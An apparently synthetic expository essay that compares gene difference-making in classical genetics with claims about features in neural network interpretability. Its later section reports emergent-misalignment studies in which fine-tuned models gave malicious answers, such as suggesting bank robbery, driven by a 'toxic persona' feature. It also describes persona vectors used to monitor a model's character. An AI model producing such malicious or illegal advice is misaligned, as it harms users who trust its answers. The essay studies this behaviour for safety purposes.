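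The insertion in purple-bw flies, a difference between classical genes, explains why they have less of one RNA in their heads than normal flies. But it doesn't explain why normal flies make that RNA in the head just when their eyes gain colour.

Factors other than the gene still matter after the cell has made the polypeptide. Molecules called chaperones help it fold and may affect its final shape. Many proteins combine several polypeptides or acquire other parts. One protein can have different functions in different places, and its sequence alone does not put it in the right place at the right time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic theory of molecular genetics has no general rules for how differences in proteins become differences in traits.

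Waters also qualifies his earlier claim about sequences. A ball's momentum explains why a window broke, but if we start the explanation earlier, we have to mention the child who kicked the ball. Similarly, a gene can explain an RNA's sequence almost completely if we start once the gene is active. If we start earlier, we have to include whatever activated the gene, and the gene becomes a smaller part of the explanation. Waters says he overlooked this in 2007. The concession is significant because a gene's importance now depends on how far back we choose to look as well as on which population we choose.

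### Joining differences to mechanisms

Scientists who study variation ask how much of it goes with each cause, and those who study development ask how an organism comes to have a trait. Defenders of the statistical approach have often said that these questions belong to different levels of analysis, so facts about development don't count against their results. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, argues that the two groups are studying the same things. He says the causes of variation in a population are the parts of the developmental mechanism that differ between individuals. He calls a mechanism with such parts a "difference mechanism".

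Tabery's main example is depression. Mice without the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that nerve cells use to take serotonin back up, have unusual serotonin levels in some regions of the brain. This shows that the gene matters to the mechanism. But the absence of the gene can't explain why some people become depressed and others don't, because we don't expect to find people who lack it. People do differ in a stretch of DNA that affects how much transporter they make, and in 2007 there was evidence that one version made them more vulnerable to stressful events. Larger studies have since failed to confirm this, so the example is poor, but Tabery's proposal doesn't depend on it.

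Mendel's wrinkled peas show why a gene difference is only part of an explanation. A starch-branching enzyme helps pea seeds develop, and wrinkled seeds differ from round ones by an insertion that disables it. The insertion is needed to explain Mendel's ratios, but explaining why the seeds wrinkle also requires an account of their chemistry. As Kaplan notes in *Beyond Versus*, a review of Tabery's later book of the same name, difference makers can help researchers find the mechanisms of development.

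However, studying natural gene differences can miss parts of a mechanism. If every plant in a population has working copies of both $A$ and $B$, neither gene varies, so the study will find neither. Biologists then have to create differences, as they do with knockouts, and the zebrafish show that even this can mislead them. Tabery allows for such experiments, but his term directs attention to the parts of a mechanism that vary, and many parts may never vary.

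### A narrower claim to defend

Redundancy and compensation make the route from genes to traits even more complicated than Rosenberg's argument required, but they still don't support his conclusion about reduction. To explain what classical geneticists knew, molecular biologists had to explain how alleles pass from parents to offspring and why one allele rather than another changes a trait in a given stock, and in many cases they have done both. They didn't also need a simple explanation of how eyes develop, because Morgan's group had no explanation of that.

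Waters therefore wins his argument by narrowing what classical genetics claimed. Sturtevant refused to identify any gene with the red colour of the eye, which is good evidence that the narrower claim is fair to the history, at least for inheritance. But it is less useful to reductionists who hoped that classical genetics would show how molecules explain whole organisms. They get an explanation of differences between organisms, under conditions that have to be specified each time. Beadle and Tatum wanted to know what genes do, and for that the difference principle was only a starting point.

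## Restating claims about neural network features as claims about differences

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks as they produce outputs. Researchers often name the features they find after a behaviour, as in "the honesty feature". Taken literally, this is the same kind of claim as "the gene for red eyes", which Sturtevant rejected. Morgan's group asked what difference a gene makes in a given stock, and researchers can likewise restate claims about a feature as claims about the difference it makes in a given network.

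### Activations and features

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It receives a passage divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers, called activations. The activations vary with the passage, but the weights, which determine how each layer calculates, stay fixed after training. The model then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

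Researchers can read every activation, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for something. A direction is a pattern across many units, and the feature's value is how strongly that pattern is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content.

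A widely used tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of which are zero, and then uses $z$ to make a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of the original list. Training aims to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula refers to honesty or any other concept. Someone labels the feature later, usually after looking at passages where it has a high value.

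Such a label describes a correlation, so researchers also change the feature to see whether it affects behaviour. In ablation, they remove it, for example by setting its value to zero or to its average. In steering, they add or subtract a multiple of its direction while the network runs. In activation patching, they replace part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity on another.

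### What a restated claim has to name

"This is the honesty feature" is a contribution claim, because it makes one feature responsible for honesty as such. The corresponding difference claim is longer:

> In model M, on inputs from set D and with the rest of the network in a specified state, changing feature F from value a to value b changes a measure of behaviour from p to q.

In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions about errors in its earlier answers. Raising feature F from 0 to 8 increases the share of replies that admit the error from 40 to 65 per cent. The earlier layers are left unchanged, and the later layers are free to respond.

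The claim needs both values because the effect depends on the contrast between them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing the target from crimson to green would stop the bird pecking but changing it to scarlet would not, so it is misleading to say that the crimson target causes the bird to peck.

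The inputs matter because p and q are averages over D. Raising F might make half the replies more honest and the other half less so, leaving the average unchanged. The difference principle in genetics required a uniform effect in all the organisms compared, so a researcher who wants an equally strong claim should also report how much the effect varies across inputs.

The background clause has to state what stays fixed and what is allowed to change. Changing F alters the activations that depend on it in later layers. A researcher can let these changes happen or hold the later activations at their original values, and the results may differ. In the zebrafish without *egfl7*, other genes became more active, so biologists did not see the effect of the mutation alone.

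The claim needs to name the measure because a vague word like "honesty" can hide what the researcher counted. A test that counts false statements also counts mistakes, jokes and fiction, and Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually require a lie to go against what the speaker believes. The claim also needs to name the model because another network has different weights, and the same direction in it may do nothing.

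Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar recommendation without drawing on genetics. They give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question with no definite target. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the kinds of intervention they allow, and which rival explanations fit their evidence equally well. For example, if adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, the experiment shows that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism.

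Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. That seems fair, since "the honesty feature" may be shorthand for a difference claim, as "the bar gene" was for Sturtevant and Beadle. But geneticists understood their shorthand because they all worked by crossing flies, while interpretability researchers use too many methods for a reader to guess the missing details.

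### Activation patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although nothing is wrong with it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
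2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Compare the three outputs.

A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

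Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.8 in the patched run. The effect is then

$$\frac{1.8 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.8}{4.0} = 0.70.$$

Giving this component the activation it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt therefore closes 70 per cent of the gap between the two runs. This is a complete difference claim, in which the component's two values are its activations on the two prompts and the background is the rest of the corrupted run.

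The figure depends on the measure. If we consider only the two answers, a logit difference of $d$ gives "Paris" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The probabilities for the three runs are 95, 27 and 86 per cent, so the patch closes about 86 per cent of the gap in probability, instead of 70 per cent of the gap in logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure and the way researchers corrupt the prompt can change which components look important.

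### What 0.70 does not mean

A score of 0.70 does not mean that the component is responsible for 70 per cent of the model's recall of where the Eiffel Tower is. Scores for different components need not add up to 1, so several might each score 0.70. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that a single score can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the patched run had given 3.8, the score would have been 1.2.

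Even a score of 1 does not show that a component works alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component carries information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit combines the two words to produce the answer. Copying the later unit's clean activity restores the answer completely, because that activity already reflects what the earlier component did.

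The score also covers only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find components that deal with the two people, but not a component that registers only that the answer should be a country, because that component's activity is the same on both prompts. Similarly, a breeder could not find an eye-colour gene if every fly in the stock had the same alleles of it.

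Finally, the result can depend on the direction of the patch. Researchers may copy clean activity into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, or corrupted activity into the clean run, which they call noising. Suppose a correct answer depends on two components, A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

| How A and B combine | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
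|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | no effect | the answer fails |
| Either is enough | the answer returns | no effect |

The first row works like *white* and *brown* in making red pigment, and the second like a pair of redundant pigment genes. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The 0.70 in the example comes from denoising, so it doesn't measure how necessary the component is.

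### Causal mediation

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to find out how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Geiger and colleagues define its main quantities for neural networks, and the example fits them directly. The total effect of changing the prompt from corrupted to clean is $3.0 - (-1.0) = 4.0$. The direct effect is what the change of prompt still adds when the component is in its clean state throughout, $3.0 - 1.8 = 1.2$. The patching score is therefore one minus the direct effect's share of the total:

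$$1 - \frac{1.2}{4.0} = 0.70.$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researcher runs another experiment, starting from the clean run and putting the component into its corrupted state. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.0, the indirect effect is 1.0, or 25 per cent of the total, whereas the other calculation makes the component look responsible for most of the change.

Both calculations are correct. The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.2, and the missing 1.8 comes from interaction between the component and the rest of the network. The component can restore most of the answer when the others are in their corrupted state, but when it fails in the clean run, the others largely make up for it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the indirect effect researchers usually estimate by patching includes such interactions. As a result,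 some components whose importance depends on others look more important than they are, and some do not show up at all. Changing the estimator or regrouping components does not reliably remove the problem.

This is a strong reason to state the background. Once each claim includes it, both results are true, because they are about the same change in the component against different backgrounds.

### Causal abstraction

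A list of difference claims does not yet explain how a network does a task. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The network should answer "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

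For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is "false", because only the first pair match. For the input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the answer is also "false", because only the second pair match. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace its result for the first pair with the result from the second input, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "true".

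This gives a prediction about the network. To test it, the researcher picks out the units that supposedly record whether the first pair match, copies their activity from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes to "true". Since both original answers were "false", copying the answer itself would not produce this change. Three possible shapes give $3^4 = 81$ inputs, and so $81^2 = 6{,}561$ such tests for these units alone. The share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. In practice the agreement is usually only approximate.

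Each test checks one difference claim, but the algorithm predicts the results of all the tests in advance. Correct predictions across the tests are much better evidence about what the units stand for than a single change in behaviour. This evidence still depends on how the researcher matches the network's activity to the steps of the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible matching can fit any network to any algorithm. A good score therefore means little unless the researcher limits how complicated the matching may be.

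### Woodward and Waters

Much of this work draws on James Woodward, a philosopher who holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Geiger and colleagues cite him for their account of when a variable $X$ in a network depends on another variable $Y$. There must be two values of $Y$, $y$ and $y'$, and some setting $z$ of the other variables, such that

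$$\mathcal{F}_X(z, y) \neq \mathcal{F}_X(z, y'),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_X$ is the rule that determines $X$. This has the same form as the claim about purple eyes, $f(g_1, b, e) \neq f(g_0, b, e)$. But Geiger and colleagues require only that some suitable background exists, whereas a breeder has to say which one.

Other authors use Woodward in similar ways. Williams and colleagues cite him for the idea that a good mechanistic explanation tells us how to change or control what it explains. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat causal abstraction as a framework that unites intervention-based interpretability methods. But neither Williams and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues discuss Waters. Applying his reading of genetics to neural networks is therefore an inference from his argument, not a position he or they have defended. This is a fairly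 small step, because Waters built his 2007 account of actual difference makers on Woodward's theory.

### How the parts correspond

| Classical genetics | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| two alleles of a gene, such as + and pr | two values of a feature, a and b |
| the genetic background | the other activations |
| the breeding stock | the set of inputs, D |
| the trait, such as eye colour | the measure of behaviour |

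Researchers can isolate a single difference more easily than breeders can. If they run the same input twice and change one activation in one of the runs, nothing else differs at the moment of the change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that the input and the intervention fully determine a network's activations and scores. Rickle and colleagues needed ten generations of crosses to get red-eyed and white-eyed flies with nearly the same genetic background.

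Background effects are just as important in networks as in flies. Geneticists call interactions between genes epistasis. According to *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025), the word originally meant that one gene variant cancels the effect of another, and now covers any interaction between the effects of mutations. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) applies the term to a network trained on DNA sequences, and measures it as the effect of removing two parts together minus the sum of their separate effects:

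$$E_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B.$$

Removing one part raised the network's error by 0.0218 and removing the other raised it by 0.0064, but removing both raised it by 2.0400, so nearly all of the effect came from their interaction. Testing parts one at a time would have missed this, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With $L$ parts, each present or absent, there are $2^L - (L + 1)$ possible interactions, or 1,013 for ten parts.

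The table makes the background and the inputs look more separate than they are. A breeder can move the same stock to a different bottle, but a network's other activations come from the input, so choosing D also determines most of the background. Inputs can also make two features impossible to separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from such texts cannot find a separate feature for each. Similarly, a breeder could not tell two neighbouring genes apart without seeing a recombinant.

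A feature can also take any value in a continuous range, whereas Bridges compared two alleles. Testing a feature only at 0 and 8 does not show what happens at 4 or 20. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effects of steering depend heavily on its strength, the layer and the prompts.

### Features depend on how researchers find them

The analogy is weakest where it treats a feature like a locus. Bridges could place purple on the second chromosome by counting recombinants, regardless of what the gene did in the eye. Other geneticists could repeat the cross with different neighbouring genes and find the same location. A feature has no comparable location. Researchers know where the activations are, but they choose a method to divide them into features, and another method may divide them differently.

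Even the same method can give different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. In one case, with about 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent. The paper concludes that researchers should treat the features an autoencoder finds as a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, not as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

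The disagreement is less serious than that number makes it seem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the text. The others mostly respond to rare details of wording and tend to lie within the same regions of activity each time, so the autoencoders often agree on the region but divide it differently.

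Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. They think researchers should choose the division that best serves their purpose, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the real level. A difference claim is compatible with this view because it remains true of a particular direction even if no other autoencoder finds that direction. Another laboratory can test the claim if the researcher publishes the numbers that define the direction.

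But we cannot tell from such a claim whether two laboratories have found the same feature. Geneticists had the complementation test, which usually settled whether two mutations were in the same gene. Interpretability researchers can measure how similar two directions are, but they have no equally decisive test.

### States the network never enters

Bridges' purple-eyed flies all grew up with two copies of pr, so their cells were in a state that a fly can reach by itself. Patching is more like Beadle and Ephrussi's experiments, which moved eye tissue from one larva to another. Patching combines activity from two separate runs and may produce a mixture that no input would.

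Grant and colleagues show this with simple geometry. Suppose the natural states of two units, plotted as points, fill a circle of radius $r$. Take the horizontal position of a point at the far right edge and the vertical position of a point at the top. Each value is natural, but the combined point lies at a distance of

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

from the centre, which is outside the circle. Checking that F sometimes takes the value b on inputs from D is therefore not enough to ensure that the whole state is natural. Grant and colleagues also found such departures in practice with several common methods, and they mention experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

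Some of these departures are harmless because they do not affect what the later layers compute. Others activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, which may produce the output the researcher expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) called one version of this problem an "interpretability illusion". Critics replied that it may rarely occur in practice.

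In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for the problem by building hidden pathways into four language models. None of their ordinary test prompts activated these pathways, so switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Two common measures of how far an intervention had moved the activations from their natural range identified these cases poorly. Restricting the later units to their usual ranges and checking how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but this was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of the problem in three of the unmodified models and possible cases in the fourth.

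A difference claim can be true even when an intervention works through a hidden pathway, since moving F from a to b did change the behaviour from p to q. But the claim's truth does not show that the network uses F in this way without the intervention. To infer that, a researcher also needs evidence that the later layers work during the intervention as they do on ordinary inputs.

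## Experiments on feature differences in language models

Patching can put a network into a state it would never enter by itself, but researchers can also compare two models that both run normally. They usually get such a pair by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The original model then corresponds to the normal fly, and the fine-tuned model to the mutant.

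The parallel is rough, because fine-tuning can change many weights at once. The two versions are more like fly stocks that have bred separately for years than flies that differ in one gene. To explain a difference in their behaviour, researchers have to find which internal difference matters and then test it by itself.

### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

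Wang, Dupré la Tour et al. (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested them on 44 unrelated questions, counting answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The copies trained on wrong answers were broadly misaligned. One trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The copies trained on correct answers were not misaligned, so fine-tuning on these subjects was not enough to cause misalignment.

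To find the internal difference, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They measured each feature's average value on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much they had risen, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.
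4. They steered the misaligned copies in the opposite direction with the same ten features.
5. They read the passages on which each of the ten had its highest values.

The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth in step 2. It is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

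This is good evidence for a difference claim, since the effect appeared in both directions and in several fine-tuned copies. It is much weaker evidence that the toxic persona is *the* misalignment feature. Adding that feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while adding one of the sarcasm features increased falsehoods. No single feature produced exactly the pattern of misbehavior seen in any of the fine-tuned copies.

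None of the nine features that rose most during fine-tuning is among the final ten, so the size of an internal difference was a poor guide to its effect. The steering experiments also used the highest steering strength that kept the answers coherent, so they do not show what would happen if someone returned the toxic persona in a misaligned copy to exactly its earlier value. That experiment would be the closest equivalent of Waters' test with the Corollas.

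The feature may still be useful as a warning. It was already clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the copies gave no misaligned answers in the test at that level. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad answers for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Wang and colleagues admit that this was a fairly easy case, because they knew which misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

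### The same experiment on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the study on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They improved the comparison by fine-tuning two copies of each model on the same subject, one with harmful answers and one with sound ones. Changes caused only by training on medicine or law should then appear in both copies and cancel out.

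They chose 126 changed features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and added each to an aligned model. Each test used eight questions, with 30 answers per question. The last two columns give the share of answers that were misaligned.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Best feature, by steering | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
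| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The basic finding therefore holds well beyond GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 features each, picked at random from those that had changed most. These features caused almost no coherent misalignment, at most 0.2 per cent on average. Most differences between an aligned and a misaligned model evidently have nothing to do with the misalignment. The size of a feature's change again did not predict its effect.

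The results are hard to interpret as measures of how much each feature contributes to misalignment. In Gemma 3, steering with one feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never made more than 35 per cent misaligned, and a feature cannot have contributed 62 points to an effect of 35. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 27.5 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Lowering a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced this to about 1 per cent, and so did raising a different feature for polite uncertainty. If each feature's contribution were the amount of misalignment that changing it removes, the two contributions would add up to nearly twice the total, as happens with *white* and *brown* in the fly's red pigment.

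In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment when added did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models. "Adding F to an aligned model causes misalignment" and "subtracting F from a misaligned model removes the misalignment" are separate difference claims, so researchers have to test both.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to make features more active by training. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the features, and fine-tuned the models on them. Twenty-one of the features became more active, but the models tended to produce something like web text. The researchers then selected documents for three of the features and edited them into answers to questions. After training on these, the share of misaligned answers never exceeded 4.6 per cent, and many answers were incoherent. Making a feature more active may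 therefore have little effect if the rest of the model changes differently, though the increases here may have been too small.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in work at Anthropic in 2025, begin with a trait instead of a list of unlabelled features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of a character trait. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, and subtract the averages:

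$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Steering with $v$ can strengthen or suppress the trait. Developers can also monitor whether a model's character is changing by measuring how far its activations lie along $v$. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists commonly use, and combined them by simple arithmetic.

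A persona vector is a difference by construction, but it averages over everything that differed between the two sets of responses. If the cruel responses were also shorter, $v$ partly reflects brevity. Calling it "the cruelty vector" leaves out the comparison that defined it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, controlled for this by keeping the text the same. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, processed identical responses after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a small group of directions, or subspace, for each of four domains, including code and medicine. The four subspaces overlapped far more than chance would allow. Nadaf did all this before any fine-tuning on bad data, and then intervened at different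 times:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | The same with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| none, after fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| remove it only when the finished model answers | about a third fewer | no reduction |
| add it to the model before any fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | none |

These results support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the model already represents bad characters and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of them more active. But they come from a single model, and removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless adviser at all, in which case the result is less specific than it looks.

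Removing the subspace during training prevents all of the misalignment, while removing it afterwards prevents about 36 per cent. Both figures are correct difference claims about different moments, and a contribution claim gives no basis for choosing between them. Waters conceded something similar when he said that a gene's share in an explanation depends on how early the explanation begins.

### False differences

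Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a base model, which just continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some requests. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that works on both models at once. Each feature $j$ has a single value $f_j$ for a given text but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the base direction has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

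The standard method found 3,176 of these chat-only features, but most of them were false differences. The method penalises each feature by

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

and this penalty can erase a direction that the base model does use. As a simplified example, let $f_j = 1$, let $c$ be a concept's true strength in one of the models, and suppose training picks the length $d$ that minimises

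$$(c - d)^2 + 0.4\,d.$$

The best length is $c - 0.2$, or zero if $c$ is below 0.2. A concept with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model then gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, so the crosscoder shows it as missing from the base model even though the base model has it.

The crosscoder also creates a false difference when it represents the same concept with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one "chat-only" and one "base-only", that pointed in exactly the same direction.

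To detect both errors, they measured how well each chat-only direction, suitably scaled, could explain the base model's activations. A feature specific to the chat model should explain almost none of those activations. They also trained a crosscoder that drops the penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of its chat-only features passed the test.

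They then tested whether the features affected the chat model's behaviour. They took activations from the base model, added a set of chat features, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. With the new crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most specific to chat closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the old crosscoder, the features that looked most specific to chat did no better than the rest.

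Minder and colleagues' result counts against only those difference claims that rest on comparing two lists of features. Claims of the form "the chat model has this feature and the base model lacks it" were often false. The result does not support contribution claims, since a false feature explains nothing however it is described. Even the better crosscoder's features together closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full responses. This crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations, much as a breeder cannot tell whether a mutant makes a new protein or makes a familiar one in the wrong tissue.

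### Steering compared with asking

If a feature's label is right, raising the feature should produce what the label describes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. A second model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a response that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction scores 0.

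| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept in text (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (best version) | 0.741 | – |
| Difference of averages, as in a persona vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The autoencoder features did badly at both detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick better features, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. A feature can therefore reliably indicate that a concept is present without being a good way to produce it. Morgan said that eye colour was only an index of a gene difference, and a feature may likewise be only an index of whatever makes the model write about a subject.

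Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which a language model had written and which tended to describe single words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, confirmed this. They labelled features using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each of several forums. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked nearly as well as one of the fine-tuning methods in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. They had also screened the features for their effect on the output, but skipping this step made only a modest difference. Since they kept only 50 features at a time from a dictionary of about 131,000, their results show that some labels predict effects but leave open whether most do.

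AxBench counts against difference claims that people infer from a feature's label without testing them. It counts more heavily against contribution claims, because if a feature is responsible for a subject, activating it should make the model write about that subject. Prompting works well, but its success doesn't count against either kind of claim. A prompt changes a huge number of activations at once, so it is hard to learn from prompting which of them produced the result.

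The benchmark also shows why claims about the effects of steering should specify its strength. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions, and in the earlier layers, too much steering reduced even the presence of the concept being steered toward. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage".

### No single list of features

An autoencoder's features depend on its random starting numbers, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting the share of features that stay the same when those numbers change, along with the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the dictionary size changes instead. If features were like chemical elements, a larger dictionary should add missing ones and leave the others unchanged.

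They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each with a dictionary of between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had no similar feature. Other features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information in a different form.

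Larger dictionaries are not always better, though. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. Training rewards using few features at once, so it favours the nine, although the six are more basic.

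To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given the parts, a language model could pick out the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions, so the larger features are not just sums of smaller ones.

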